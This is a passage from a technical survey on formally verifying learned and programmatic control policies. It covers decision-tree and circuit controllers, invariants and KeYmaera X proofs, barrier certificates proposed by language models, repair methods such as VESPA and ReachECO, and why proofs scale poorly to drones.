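They tested the method on trees that imitate neural policies. The paper gives two sets of running times, so the table shows the range:

| System | Nodes in the tree | Start states | What they proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
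| Quadrotor | 177 | two position coordinates within ±0.05, height and velocity exactly 0 | it stays in a corridor and reaches the end within 30 control periods | 84 s to 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 5 | all variables within ±0.05, plus a region with faster rotation | the pole's angle stays within 0.06 radians | 15 to 40 s |
| Acrobot, two trees | 7 and 9 | one point and a square 0.001 radians wide, at rest | the tip reaches the goal height | 100 to 113 s |
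| Mountain car | 9 | positions from −0.505 to −0.445, at rest | it reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 to 16 s |

The quadrotor result looks strong compared with an earlier proof for the neural policy that the tree imitates. That proof required splitting the start set into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each. However, the quadrotor model is simple. It lets the policy set pitch, roll and thrust directly, as if the drone could tilt instantly, and so leaves out the fast rotation that makes small drones hard to fly. The other start sets are narrow too. For example, the mountain-car proof covers 30% of the benchmark's start positions.

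The cart-pole tree pushes the cart left if the pole leans left by more than 0.014 radians or rotates left faster than 0.201 radians per second, and otherwise pushes it right. A further check extended the proof about the pole's angle to unlimited time. Because the tree does not use the cart's position or velocity, the proof does not cover them either, so it does not show that the cart stays on its track.

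A tree is not always easier to verify than a network. A network usually gives neighbouring states similar commands, so the set of states moves together. A tree may push neighbouring states in opposite directions and split the set. According to Schilling and colleagues, the computation needed depends mainly on how often the set lies across a boundary between different actions, and less on the size of the tree. When they gave the cart-pole problem to a general tool that could not exploit the tree's structure, it got stuck at the first split, in the fifth of 25 control periods. Their own method failed in a first attempt on a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down.

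They also proved that no method can be fast on every decision tree unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. A decision tree can simulate a computer with limited memory, using the state variables as memory cells and one control period for each operation. Deciding whether the closed loop reaches its goal by a deadline is then as hard as deciding whether a program on that computer accepts its input, even when the plant only adds the action to the state.

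### Twelve failures in a hundred million starts

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, used set propagation to examine how well a high score predicts safety. It should predict safety well in CartPole, because the reward stops as soon as the safety property fails. They took three VIPER trees and three policies trained with SYMPOL, each averaging at least 490 out of 500 points over 30 runs, and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. They could not do so for any of the six, and for one policy the proof reached only 27 steps. All six would have passed a ten-step test like the one Bastani and colleagues used.

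A failed proof can be a false alarm, so König and colleagues also looked for real failures from 100 million random start states. They found failures in two of the three VIPER trees. One of these, a tree of depth 10, failed within 200 steps from only 12 of the 100 million starts. A test of 1,000 runs from random starts would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one of those starts.

Whether such a rate matters depends on how often the machine runs. A machine that starts once a minute, each time from a random state, fails about once in 16 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such machines has a failure about every six days.

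König and colleagues trained 21 VIPER trees, and 20 of them failed from at least one sampled start, although most of those 20 also had lower scores. The remaining tree, another of the three high scorers, did not fail in sampling, but it could not be proved safe either, so nobody knows whether it is safe.

### Turning counterexamples into practice

An engineer whose policy fails verification could train new policies until one happens to pass. VESPA instead repairs the tree it has, in a loop:

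1. The software propagates boxes or zonotopes from the start set until one of them leaves the safe region. It drops any set that lies inside another with the same action, which saves memory without weakening the result.
2. It traces the violating set back. A pole that has already fallen too far offers nothing to learn from, so the software runs the equations of motion backwards through the recorded actions, by ten steps for CartPole, to a region where the policy might still recover.
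3. Ordinary PPO training continues for another 100,000 steps. Half of the runs start in the traced-back regions, and the other half start in normal states so that the policy does not forget how to handle them.
4. The software verifies the new tree. For CartPole, it keeps the tree only if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

König and colleagues compared VESPA with the same loop without step 2, so that all training runs started in normal states. For CartPole, they tried to prove that the pole and cart stay within their limits for 200 steps. The second task was MountainCarContinuous, in which the engine's force can take any value in a range. There "safe" means that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start position, and the software checks 16,384 narrow slices of the start range separately. The averages were as follows:

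| | Before | Plain retraining | VESPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: steps proved safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| CartPole: reward, out of 500 | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| MountainCarContinuous: share of start slices proved | 55.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| MountainCarContinuous: runs with a complete proof | none | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| MountainCarContinuous: reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

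On MountainCarContinuous the method worked as intended without reducing reward. Its failed proofs were rarely false alarms. In a separate check of the original policies, 98.6% of the unproved slices contained a starting state from which the car missed the deadline. But retraining without counterexamples also produced a complete proof in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the improvement came from additional training and from keeping only trees that verified better. Using counterexamples produced complete proofs in seven more runs and saved some time.

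Counterexamples helped more on CartPole, at least early on. VESPA reached an average of 85 proved steps after two rounds, while plain retraining needed ten rounds to get there. No run achieved a proof for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs, the verifier ran out of memory, even on a large data-centre graphics processor. The figures are therefore lower bounds, and the trees may be safe for more steps than the verifier could check.

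The fall in reward from 496 to 423 is a real drawback. König and colleagues suggest that it happened because training runs ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain retraining had the same cut-off and lost only 19 points. Half of VESPA's training runs started close to failure, which may have made some trees better at rescuing the pole but worse at keeping it up for long. The median reward was still 492, so most of the loss came from a minority of the runs.

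The number of proved steps depends on the verifier as well as the policy. A single step enlarges a typical CartPole box by no more than 0.02%, but the excess grows over time. When König and colleagues cut the troublesome part of the start box into 16 smaller boxes, in 16 of 21 cases the proof got past the step where it had failed. Part of the rise from 63.8 to 92.7 could therefore come from trees that are easier to enclose rather than safer. The 63.8 figure also isn't typical of SYMPOL trees, because the experiment excluded 13 training seeds for which the verifier ran out of memory before finding any possible violation.

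König and colleagues point out that their proofs extend about nine times as far as the ten steps covered by Bastani and colleagues. Schilling and colleagues prove their five-node tree safe with no time limit, but only for the pole's angle. VESPA's trees have up to 128 leaves, and its proofs also cover the cart's position.

### Training a program to be provable

VESPA can train only on states from which the simulated plant may really fail. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) deals with the opposite case, a good controller that the verifier cannot confirm. In its example, a short program has to steer a nonlinear oscillator with two state variables into a small target region within 120 steps while avoiding an obstacle. The program is one if-then-else statement with a linear formula in each branch. It succeeded in extensive simulations, so there were no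 failed runs to train on, but the sets that the verifier computed kept growing until they no longer fitted inside the target.

Their method, VEL, makes the size of the violation in the verifier's computed sets a quantity that training reduces. For a limit such as x ≤ b, the loss of a set is

loss = max(0, largest x in the set − b).

The combined loss of several conditions is the largest of their individual losses if all of them must hold, and the smallest if any one is enough. The loss of a whole sequence of sets is the largest loss at any step, including the distance from the target at the end. When this loss reaches zero, the policy is proved correct for that number of steps.

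The cart example shows how this guides training. Suppose that x must not exceed 0.12 in the first two steps, and that the policy pushes with −k when x is above 0, with k currently set to 1. The largest x after two steps is 0.14 − 0.01·k, so the loss is 0.02 − 0.01·k, or 0.01 when k = 1. The verifier provides no gradient, so VEL estimates one by running the verifier with k = 1.1 and k = 0.9, which gives losses of 0.009 and 0.011. The loss is lower at the larger k, so VEL increases k. The loss reaches zero at k = 2. A real program has many constants, so VEL changes all of them at once in random directions and averages the results.

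Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 standard verification problems and obtained a proved program for every one, including three for unlimited time. Seven programs passed at the first attempt, before any of this training. The other seven had also performed well in tests but failed verification because of approximation errors, and VEL's training brought their loss to zero in between 2 and 196 seconds. Wang and Zhu also ran two verification tools on neural controllers for the same problems:

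| Problem | Verifying the final program | Total time with VEL's training | Verifying a network, better of two tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, unlimited time | 1.7 s | 26 s | neither succeeded |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.6 s | 196 s | 1,512 s |
| Quadrotor | 2.2 s | 17 s | 697 s |
| Unicycle-model car | 0.8 s | 17 s | neither succeeded |
| CartPole | 9.0 s | not needed | neither succeeded |
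| MountainCar | 233 s | not needed | 52 s |

A loop that calls the verifier hundreds of times is practical only if each call takes seconds, and verification this fast is the clearest advantage of small programs here. MountainCar is the exception, because the VEL implementation does not yet handle plants with several modes efficiently. The CartPole proof covers the full start set and both failure limits, but the paper's table of specifications gives no horizon for CartPole, so the result is hard to compare with VESPA's 92.7 steps.

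Many of the start sets are small. The unicycle-model car starts with its position known to within 0.05 and its heading to within 0.01, and the oscillator starts in a square 0.02 wide. VEL also needs exact differential equations for the plant. Its training may settle at a loss above zero, in which case it produces no proof.

VEL's if-statements are soft, like DiPRL's during training, so the verifier analyses a blend of the two branches rather than the sharp choice the written program suggests. A version with sharp tests gives different commands near the boundary, so the proof does not apply to it. An engineer would have to run the blended formula on the machine or verify the sharp version separately.

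## How can a proof cover unlimited time?

A warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. König and colleagues attempted CartPole proofs that cover 200 steps, or four seconds. Repeating such a proof doesn't cover a longer run, because after 200 steps the system may be in a state that wasn't among the proof's start states.

An invariant removes the time limit. It is a set of states that meets three conditions:

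1. It contains every start state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. If the plant is in the set when a control cycle begins, the policy keeps it there throughout the cycle.

The plant starts inside the set, and every cycle that starts inside the set also ends inside it, so the plant stays inside forever. The proof therefore only has to check one cycle, from every state in the set. For example, suppose a thermostat raises the temperature by 0.5 °C per cycle if the room is at 20 °C or below, and otherwise lets it fall by 0.5 °C. The range from 19.5 to 20.5 °C is an invariant, because each cycle moves every temperature in the lower half to the upper half and vice versa.

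The hard part is finding an invariant set. The set of all states that are not yet unsafe rarely works, because it can include states from which no controller can prevent a crash, such as a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s. Bastani and colleagues used an idea similar to an invariant set for toy Pong, where the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen. They suggest that an invariant could also replace some of the approximations in their ten-step CartPole proof.

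### The braking rule

For the car approaching a stop sign, an invariant is easy to find. Let v be its speed and d its distance from the sign, or from any other stationary obstacle. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the car either accelerates at up to A or brakes at b. A state is unsafe if d is negative. The car needs v²/(2b) to stop, so a natural candidate for the invariant is

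v² ≤ 2bd.

This set contains the start states if the car starts with enough room to brake. It contains no unsafe state, because v² is never negative and so d can't be either. The third condition requires a separate argument for each of the controller's two choices.

While the car brakes, the margin 2bd − v² stays constant. The distance d shrinks at rate v and the speed v shrinks at rate b, so the margin changes at the rate −2bv + 2bv = 0.

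If the car accelerates, the distance it covers during the cycle and the distance it then needs to stop must together fit into d, as at the stop sign. The required distance grows with the length of the cycle, so the worst case is a full cycle of T seconds. Written as a condition on d, the rule for accelerating is

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

The first term is the braking distance at the current speed. The last bracket is the distance the car covers during the cycle. That distance is counted once because the car drives it, and another A/b times because the speed gained during the cycle increases the braking distance by that amount.

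With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the threshold is 33.33 + 2.68, or about 36.0 metres. A car that accelerates at exactly that distance reaches 20.2 m/s with 34.0 metres left, which is just enough to stop.

The rule also makes it easy to check a learned program. Take a small decision tree for the same car:

```
if d > 60 and v <= 25:   accelerate at 2
else:                    brake at 6
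```

The accelerating leaf covers many states, but only the one with the shortest distance and highest speed needs checking, because the condition is hardest to meet there. At 60 metres and 25 m/s, the car needs 55.4 metres to accelerate for one step and then stop, so the tree is safe for unlimited time from every state in the invariant. Without an invariant, checking single decisions would show little about later steps. If the distance threshold were 50 metres, a car at 53 metres and 25 m/s would accelerate although it could only just stop. A tenth of a second later, it would have 50.5 metres left and need 52.9 to stop.

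### Writing the rule as a theorem

Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating such claims, and KeYmaera X is a program for proving them. The braking rule looks like this, in a form adapted from the stop-sign example of Fulton and colleagues:

```
v² ≤ 2bd  and  v ≥ 0  and  A ≥ 0  and  b > 0   →
[ ( ( a := −b   ∪   ?(d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)); a := A );
    t := 0;
    { d' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T }
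  )* ]  d ≥ 0
```

The first line describes the start states. ∪ means a choice between two actions, and a question mark introduces a test that must hold for the run to continue. The curly brackets contain the equations of motion, which apply for at most T seconds and only while the car isn't reversing. The star means that everything inside the round brackets can repeat any number of times, so the horizon is unlimited. The square brackets mean that d ≥ 0 holds after every possible run.

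To prove a formula with a star, the user supplies an invariant J. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) gives the rule: if the start condition P implies J, one pass through the loop α preserves J, and J implies the safety property Q, then P implies that Q holds after any number of passes. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) uses a small loop to show how the software handles these three conditions. The software splits the second condition into one branch per choice and reduces each branch to arithmetic, which an algorithm called quantifier elimination can decide. For the equations of motion, it is often enough to examine a rate of change, as with the braking margin, without solving the equations.

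The proof keeps A, b and T as symbols, so it covers every combination of engine, brakes and computer. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) notes that the proof for a similar model covers infinitely many designs. The proof also allows the controller to brake at any time, so the guarantee applies to any policy that accelerates only when the test allows it, whether that policy is a tree, a formula or a neural network behind a guard.

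*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves the same distance condition for a robot that drives along arcs in a plane. The model picks an arbitrary obstacle in every cycle, so the proof covers the nearest one without the model having to search for it. With moving obstacles, the robot can't guarantee that there will be no collision, because a pedestrian can walk into it while it is parked. The paper therefore proves weaker properties, such as that the robot is stationary whenever a collision happens. A stricter version also requires the robot to stop only where others have room to avoid it. If an obstacle moves at up to V, reacts within τ seconds and brakes at bₒ, the stopped robot must be more than V²/(2bₒ) + τV away from it.

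A robot that never moves would satisfy all these safety properties, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robot can still reach its waypoints and pass intersections.

These proofs take human work. According to Bohrer, KeYmaera X can solve many simpler problems automatically, but for others the user has to choose the proof techniques, while a small trusted core checks each step. Proofs also need maintenance. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), on software for self-driving vehicles, reports redoing an existing proof from scratch because the current KeYmaera X no longer has several of the old proof commands.

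*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) shows that a badly chosen model can even let a faulty controller pass. Suppose every cycle begins by testing whether the car can still stop before the obstacle. If the test fails, the run ends and the formula ignores it. When a controller drives too fast, the proof therefore leaves out its dangerous runs, which should have made the proof fail. KeYmaera X accepts such a controller with the weak invariant that the car has not yet passed the obstacle. The remedy is a stronger invariant that includes the car's speed. A wet road is a different problem, because it makes the model's value for b wrong.

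### Barrier certificates

An invariant can also take the form of a function. A barrier certificate B assigns a number to every state so that

- B ≥ 0 in every start state,
- B < 0 in every unsafe state, and
- B is rising wherever B = 0.

On any run from a start state to an unsafe one, B would have to fall through zero, but the plant's motion increases B wherever B = 0. The braking margin 2bd − v² works in nearly the same way, except that it stays constant under braking, and the acceleration rule keeps it from falling below zero within a cycle.

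Sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial B. The expression x² − 2xy + 2y² can't be negative because it equals (x − y)² + y², a sum of squares. The software treats the coefficients of B as unknowns and looks for values that make the expression in each condition a sum of squares. Efficient numerical solvers exist for this optimisation problem, but they make rounding errors. The method suits plants with polynomial equations.

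Another approach is to learn B from examples. A program fits a small neural network or formula to sampled states, and an SMT solver looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the examples and fits B again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, B is a valid certificate. Some solvers check the conditions only up to a small numerical tolerance, so a possible violation within that tolerance leaves it unclear whether B is valid.

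Certificates accepted under these approximations can fail when checked against the exact conditions. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, rechecked certificates from published tools this way. One tool, which learns polynomial certificates for stability and checks them by sums of squares, had solved seven of eight problems by its own standards, but only three of the seven certificates passed. For FOSSIL 2.0, which trains neural certificates and checks them with a solver, five of eight certificates passed.

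### Language models that propose certificates

In LLM2Cert, a language model proposes the certificate and, if needed, a control policy. Other software then has to prove every condition exactly. SMT solvers try most conditions first, with a limit of 30 seconds each. Any conditions they can't settle go to Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a proof. A language model also writes the Lean proof and uses the error messages to correct failed attempts.

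Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a plant that has two state variables:

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀
x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The plant starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Both commands must lie between −1 and 1. The model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,  u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²),  u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

B is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, which separates the start states from the disc. The solvers quickly proved the conditions on the start states, the unsafe states and the commands. The last condition, that B rises everywhere on the circle, contains a cosine, and the solvers could not prove it. The third attempt in Lean succeeded with a short argument. On the circle, the two commands raise B at a rate of at least 1, the plant's own motion lowers it at a rate of at most 0.7, and the cosine term never lowers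 it. B therefore rises at a rate of at least 0.3. The policy is a pair of short formulas, so this is a programmatic policy with a proof for unlimited time, although the plant is a mathematical exercise.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 problems. Eighty came from the literature, 11 were harder versions of these, and 14 were new ones with many variables. The problems cover both stability and safety.

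| Method | Literature | Harder versions | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 of 80 | 4 of 11 | 5 of 14 | 63 of 105 |
| Solvers only | 53 of 80 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 14 | 57 of 105 |
| Lean only | 57 of 80 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 14 | 60 of 105 |
| Full LLM2Cert | 66 of 80 | 7 of 11 | 8 of 14 | 81 of 105 |

The solvers and Lean are good at different problems. Cao and colleagues tested both on the same 81 successful certificates. The solvers alone confirmed all 41 certificates for polynomial plants, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean confirmed 34 of those 40 and took about ten minutes for each.

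The success rate falls from 83% on the published problems to 60% on the other 25. Those 25 are harder, but the language model may also have seen published certificates during training. Either way, a poor proposal only wastes time. The language model can't change the conditions, unlike in the gripper example from PLCWorld, where a language model wrote both the program and the properties to check.

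### Sorting states into groups

Finding a formula such as v² ≤ 2bd requires some insight into the plant. Predicate abstraction builds an invariant from simple yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, which sort the states into a finite number of groups. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) applies it to tree ensembles, policies that add up the scores several decision trees give each action and select the action with the highest total.

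One of the paper's test problems is based on logistics at Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive in one order and the factory needs them in another, so the policy has to store some on racks in the meantime. A state is unsafe if every rack is occupied. The single predicate "at least one rack is free" divides the states into two groups, those with a free rack and those without. The software uses a solver to check whether the policy can ever take the plant from the first group to the second in one step. If it can't, the first group is an invariant.

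A yes answer may be a false alarm, because the solver may have picked a state that no run reaches. The software then adds another predicate, perhaps "at least two racks are free", and repeats the check on the smaller groups. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this refinement for neural policies. With more groups, the software draws an arrow from one group to another wherever a step between them is possible. If no path of arrows leads from a start state to an unsafe one, the groups reachable from the start states together form an invariant.

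Every possible arrow requires a solver query, so speed matters. Veritas, the solver for tree ensembles, accepts only ranges for single variables, so the method expresses other linear conditions as extra trees. Where a condition fails, an extra tree lowers an action's score so much that the policy can't choose that action. On all but the smallest problems, Veritas was at least ten times as fast as general solvers. The ensembles had learned from neural policies and performed about as well, but were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify.

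The method requires each step of the plant to follow linear formulas or fall within fixed bounds, which excludes the braking distance because its formula contains v². An ensemble is also harder to read than a single tree, because no one tree determines the action.

### Repairing a controller until the proof succeeds

Reachability analysis can find an invariant without anyone guessing it. When software computes one cycle of the thermostat from the range 19.5 to 20.5 °C, it gets the same range back. Even if it rounds each result outwards by 0.01 °C, the range grows once, to 19.49 to 20.51 °C, and then stays the same. The range is then a fixed point, meaning that every state the plant can reach at the next step is already in the current set. If no unsafe state has appeared by then, none ever will, so a proof over a limited number of steps holds for unlimited time. In a plant whose states drift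 apart, the set keeps growing and never reaches a fixed point.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) combines this analysis with automatic repair in a method called ReachECO. The method works on controllers that are exact Boolean circuits. Kresse and Lampert designed these controllers in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) to run on fast, low-energy hardware. The circuit first compares each sensor reading with a series of thresholds. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30, for example, a reading of 24 becomes the bits 1, 1, 0. Small lookup tables, each with up to six input bits, then combine the bits into a command. Readings between the same two thresholds produce the same bits, so the circuit divides the state space into boxes, or cells, with one fixed command each. The analysis can therefore use the controller's exact commands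 and only has to approximate the plant.

ReachECO works as follows:

1. The software moves boxes of states forward, cuts them at the borders between cells and checks the motion between control steps. To save memory, it merges boxes in the same cell. If a merged box causes an alarm, it repeats the step with separate boxes.
2. If an alarm remains, it tries other commands in the box concerned. A command counts as a solution only if a safe command also exists in every box that may follow, for as many steps as the search looks ahead.
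3. If there is no solution, it goes back one step and tries to correct the controller there, looking one step further ahead.
4. Corrections may demand different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver picks one command per cell that satisfies all of them. It prefers commands close to the original ones.
5. The forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect. It ends at a fixed point, at a step limit or with the answer "unknown".

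The braking car shows why the search has to go backwards. At 19.8 m/s and 35 metres from the obstacle, it can still stop. If it accelerates instead, a tenth of a second later it is travelling at 20 m/s with 33.0 metres left and needs 33.3 to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle about three seconds later. A search that starts from the crash has to go back about 30 cycles before changing a command can prevent it. ReachECO therefore records losing states, from which no available command prevents a later violation, and treats them as unsafe from then on.

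The final repair is a small extra circuit that detects the affected cells and adds a stored correction to the command. The controller is unchanged in all other cells, whereas retraining can change its behaviour anywhere.

### Cruise control, docking and a car

The first test was adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit a slower one ahead. The start states covered about 96% of those from which a collision is avoidable, at distances of up to 100. All five trained controllers needed repairs, and for all five the analysis reached a fixed point within 200 steps. Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with several ways of retraining:

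| Method | Given the losing states? | Proof | Time | Policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining the same circuits | yes | yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining neural networks | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only correction | no | yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining neural networks in simulation | no | no | 47 s | 41% |

The repaired controllers also earned more reward, averaging 3,861 compared with 2,434 before repair. In a smaller version of the task, with distances of up to 30, repair took 163 seconds without recording losing states, 29 seconds when ReachECO recorded them as it went, and 3 seconds when it was given the exact set. For this task, an engineer can derive the exact set by hand with a braking calculation like the one above, and supplying it made repair about 50 times as fast as using no record.

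The second test was a docking manoeuvre in two dimensions. No entry in a 2025 verification competition had proved safety over the required 40 steps for the full set of start states. ReachECO proved three controllers safe from a larger set, taking 15 to 65 minutes for each. It had to follow the sets of states for more than 850 steps, until all of them had reached the docking point, and the guarantee ends there. The first controller had never failed in simulation but still needed changes in five cells, and the second needed none. The third failed in about a quarter of simulated runs and needed 3,309 changes.

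In the third test, a simulated car had to steer past two obstacles. It had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but the analysis raised an alarm at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. The sampled runs almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the changes there prevent rare accidents or only false alarms.

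The proofs depend on formulas, specific to each benchmark, that bound the plant's motion between time steps. Kresse and colleagues derived the first versions with the help of generative AI and then checked them themselves. A KeYmaera X proof relies less on such manual checks, because the tool's core checks every step of the proof.

### Is a Boolean circuit readable?

Kresse and Lampert describe the connections in their circuits as sparse and interpretable because an engineer can trace which readings influence a command. This is useful, but an engineer who knows only that a command depends on distance and speed can't predict when the car will brake. The engineer could in principle list every cell with its command, but for the docking controller that list would have more than 330 million entries, since the 3,309 changed cells were less than 0.001% of the total.

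These circuits can therefore be verified, but they are not programs that a person would read. The repairs are easier to understand because each one amounts to a rule such as "if the state is in this box, steer slightly further left". An engineer could review 39 such rules for the car, but 3,309 would be too many.

The analysis is tractable because every cell is a box with a single command, and a decision tree that tests one variable at a time has the same property. ReachECO should therefore also work on readable trees, though Kresse and colleagues tried it only on circuits. Each repair would add a test to the tree, much as Bastani and colleagues corrected their Pong tree by hand.

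### Why the answer may be "unknown"

Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. This means no algorithm can determine in finite time, for every such system, whether the system can reach an unsafe state. Many systems are easy to check, as the braking car shows, but any general method will sometimes stop without an answer or run forever.

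LLM2Cert left 24 of its 105 problems unresolved, and someone working with KeYmaera X may never think of a suitable invariant. ReachECO provably finds a repair whenever its approximations can confirm one, but only if it tries every command at every step. In the cruise-control task with distances of up to 100, searching over 11 commands was too slow, so Kresse and colleagues restricted the search to full braking. After an "unknown" result, an engineer can try smaller boxes, a different invariant or a simpler policy, but the result doesn't show which of these would help or whether the controller is unsafe.

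## Why do proofs become so much harder for drones and vehicles?

Most of the proofs so far concern systems with two to four state variables. A quadrotor needs twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. If a verifier divides the range of each variable into ten cells, CartPole's four variables give 10,000 cells and the quadrotor's twelve give a trillion. At a million cells a second, a computer would check CartPole in a hundredth of a second and the quadrotor in eleven and a half days. Ten cells per variable is coarse, and with 100 the quadrotor would take over 30 billion years. Because of this growth, *Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for a Quadrotor UAV with Formal Safety Guarantees* (Serry, Chang and Liu, 2024) considers methods that divide up the whole state space inapplicable to quadrotors.

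Reachability analysis avoids some of this computation because it follows only the states that the closed loop may reach. But the same growth returns when the computed set becomes too large and the software has to split the box of starting states. Splitting every variable's range in half produces 16 boxes for CartPole and 4,096 for a quadrotor, and splitting it into four produces 256 and nearly 17 million. Even on CartPole, the verifier ran out of memory in most of VESPA's runs.

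Other vehicles add more variables. A car on a flat road needs at least four (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), so three neighbouring cars add at least twelve and multiply the number of cells by another trillion. Their drivers' choices are also unknown. A common cruise-control benchmark avoids this problem by fixing in advance how the car ahead brakes, whereas a proof for real traffic would have to cover every way its driver might brake.

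### Nonlinear plants

A linear plant maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. A nonlinear plant bends the set, so the verifier has to enclose the bent shape in a simpler one. Air resistance, for example, grows with the square of the speed v. Between 10 and 20 m/s, v² lies between the lines 30v − 225 and 30v − 200, which form a band 25 wide. If the verifier splits the speed range in half and fits new lines to each half, the bands are only 6.25 wide. Splitting improves precision quickly, but a term with several variables may need splitting in each of them.

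Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) note in *Polyhedral Enclosures* that efficient methods exist for neural controllers on linear plants, but few methods for nonlinear plants scale well. Even a small flying machine can be so nonlinear that the tools fail before they compute anything. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a centimetre-scale glider that imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. It has six state variables, and its controller is a tiny network with 11 hidden units and 77 weights and constants. The difficulty comes from the aerodynamics, because lift and drag depend on the angle at which air meets the wing, through formulas with square roots, sines and a smooth switch between two sets of coefficients.

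CORA, a widely used reachability tool, works with the first and second derivatives of the plant's equations. For the glider, these had more terms than MATLAB, in which CORA runs, can handle. Kessler and colleagues then simplified the equations by restricting the pitch angle and leaving the glider's rotation out of the formula for the airflow angle. CORA could now run, but the computed set still grew exponentially after relatively few steps for any reasonably large start set, so they had to divide the start set into small pieces and combine the results. They originally wanted to prove that the glider stays close to its path for unlimited time, but CORA can't prove properties over unlimited time, and the glider's dynamics are too complex for KeYmaera X and similar tools.

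### Long horizons and disturbances

Each step adds a small enclosure error, and the closed loop then stretches or shrinks the errors from earlier steps. If every step adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the total after k steps is

ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

Suppose each step adds an error of ε = 0.001 and the loop stretches existing errors by 5% per step, so L = 1.05. The total error is 0.21 after 50 steps and 346 after 200, by which time the computed reachable set is useless. If the loop instead shrinks errors by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 0.01. A long horizon is therefore mainly a problem when neighbouring runs drift apart. A controller that pulls them together makes the proof easier, whether it is a program or a network.

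Disturbances add unknowns at every step. A wind with three components adds 150 unknowns to a 50-step quadrotor proof, on top of the twelve in the start state. A verifier can avoid tracking them all by enlarging the set a little at each step, but this acts like a larger ε. Benchmarks usually leave disturbances out. One of the few exceptions lets a car's acceleration vary by up to 0.0001, a much smaller disturbance than a gust of wind.

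### How far verifiers get with neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for verification tools, with a category for plants with neural controllers. Its 2025 benchmarks are a useful point of comparison for programs because they show what a verifier can do when the controller is not simple. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reran these benchmarks in *Closing the Loop* with several tools and their own new one, CLIPPER.

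CLIPPER treats the controller and the plant, over all steps, as one large calculation. It encloses each nonlinear part of the network and of the plant's equations between two linear functions, much like the two lines for air resistance. At first it passes only boxes from one step to the next. If these are too loose, it expresses the bounds as formulas in the start state, which preserve the relations between variables. If that is still not enough, it splits the problem by fixing whether a network unit is on or off, or by dividing the range of a state variable at any step. A graphics processor can work on many of the pieces at once.

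Eight of the twelve benchmark tasks have a property that appears to be true, so a verifier can hope to prove it. CLIPPER proved six of them:

| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Steering a simple car to a target | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control (turning a rigid body) | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof |
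| Navigation, ordinary network | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, robustly trained network | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |

No tool in the comparison proved the quadrotor's property, even though the drone only has to reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, with no obstacles or wind, and six of its twelve variables start at exactly zero. The number of variables alone can't explain the failure, because CLIPPER took 14.6 seconds to compute the reachable set of an aeroplane that also has twelve variables, although the property in that task is false. A proof also needs a reachable set tight enough to establish the property.

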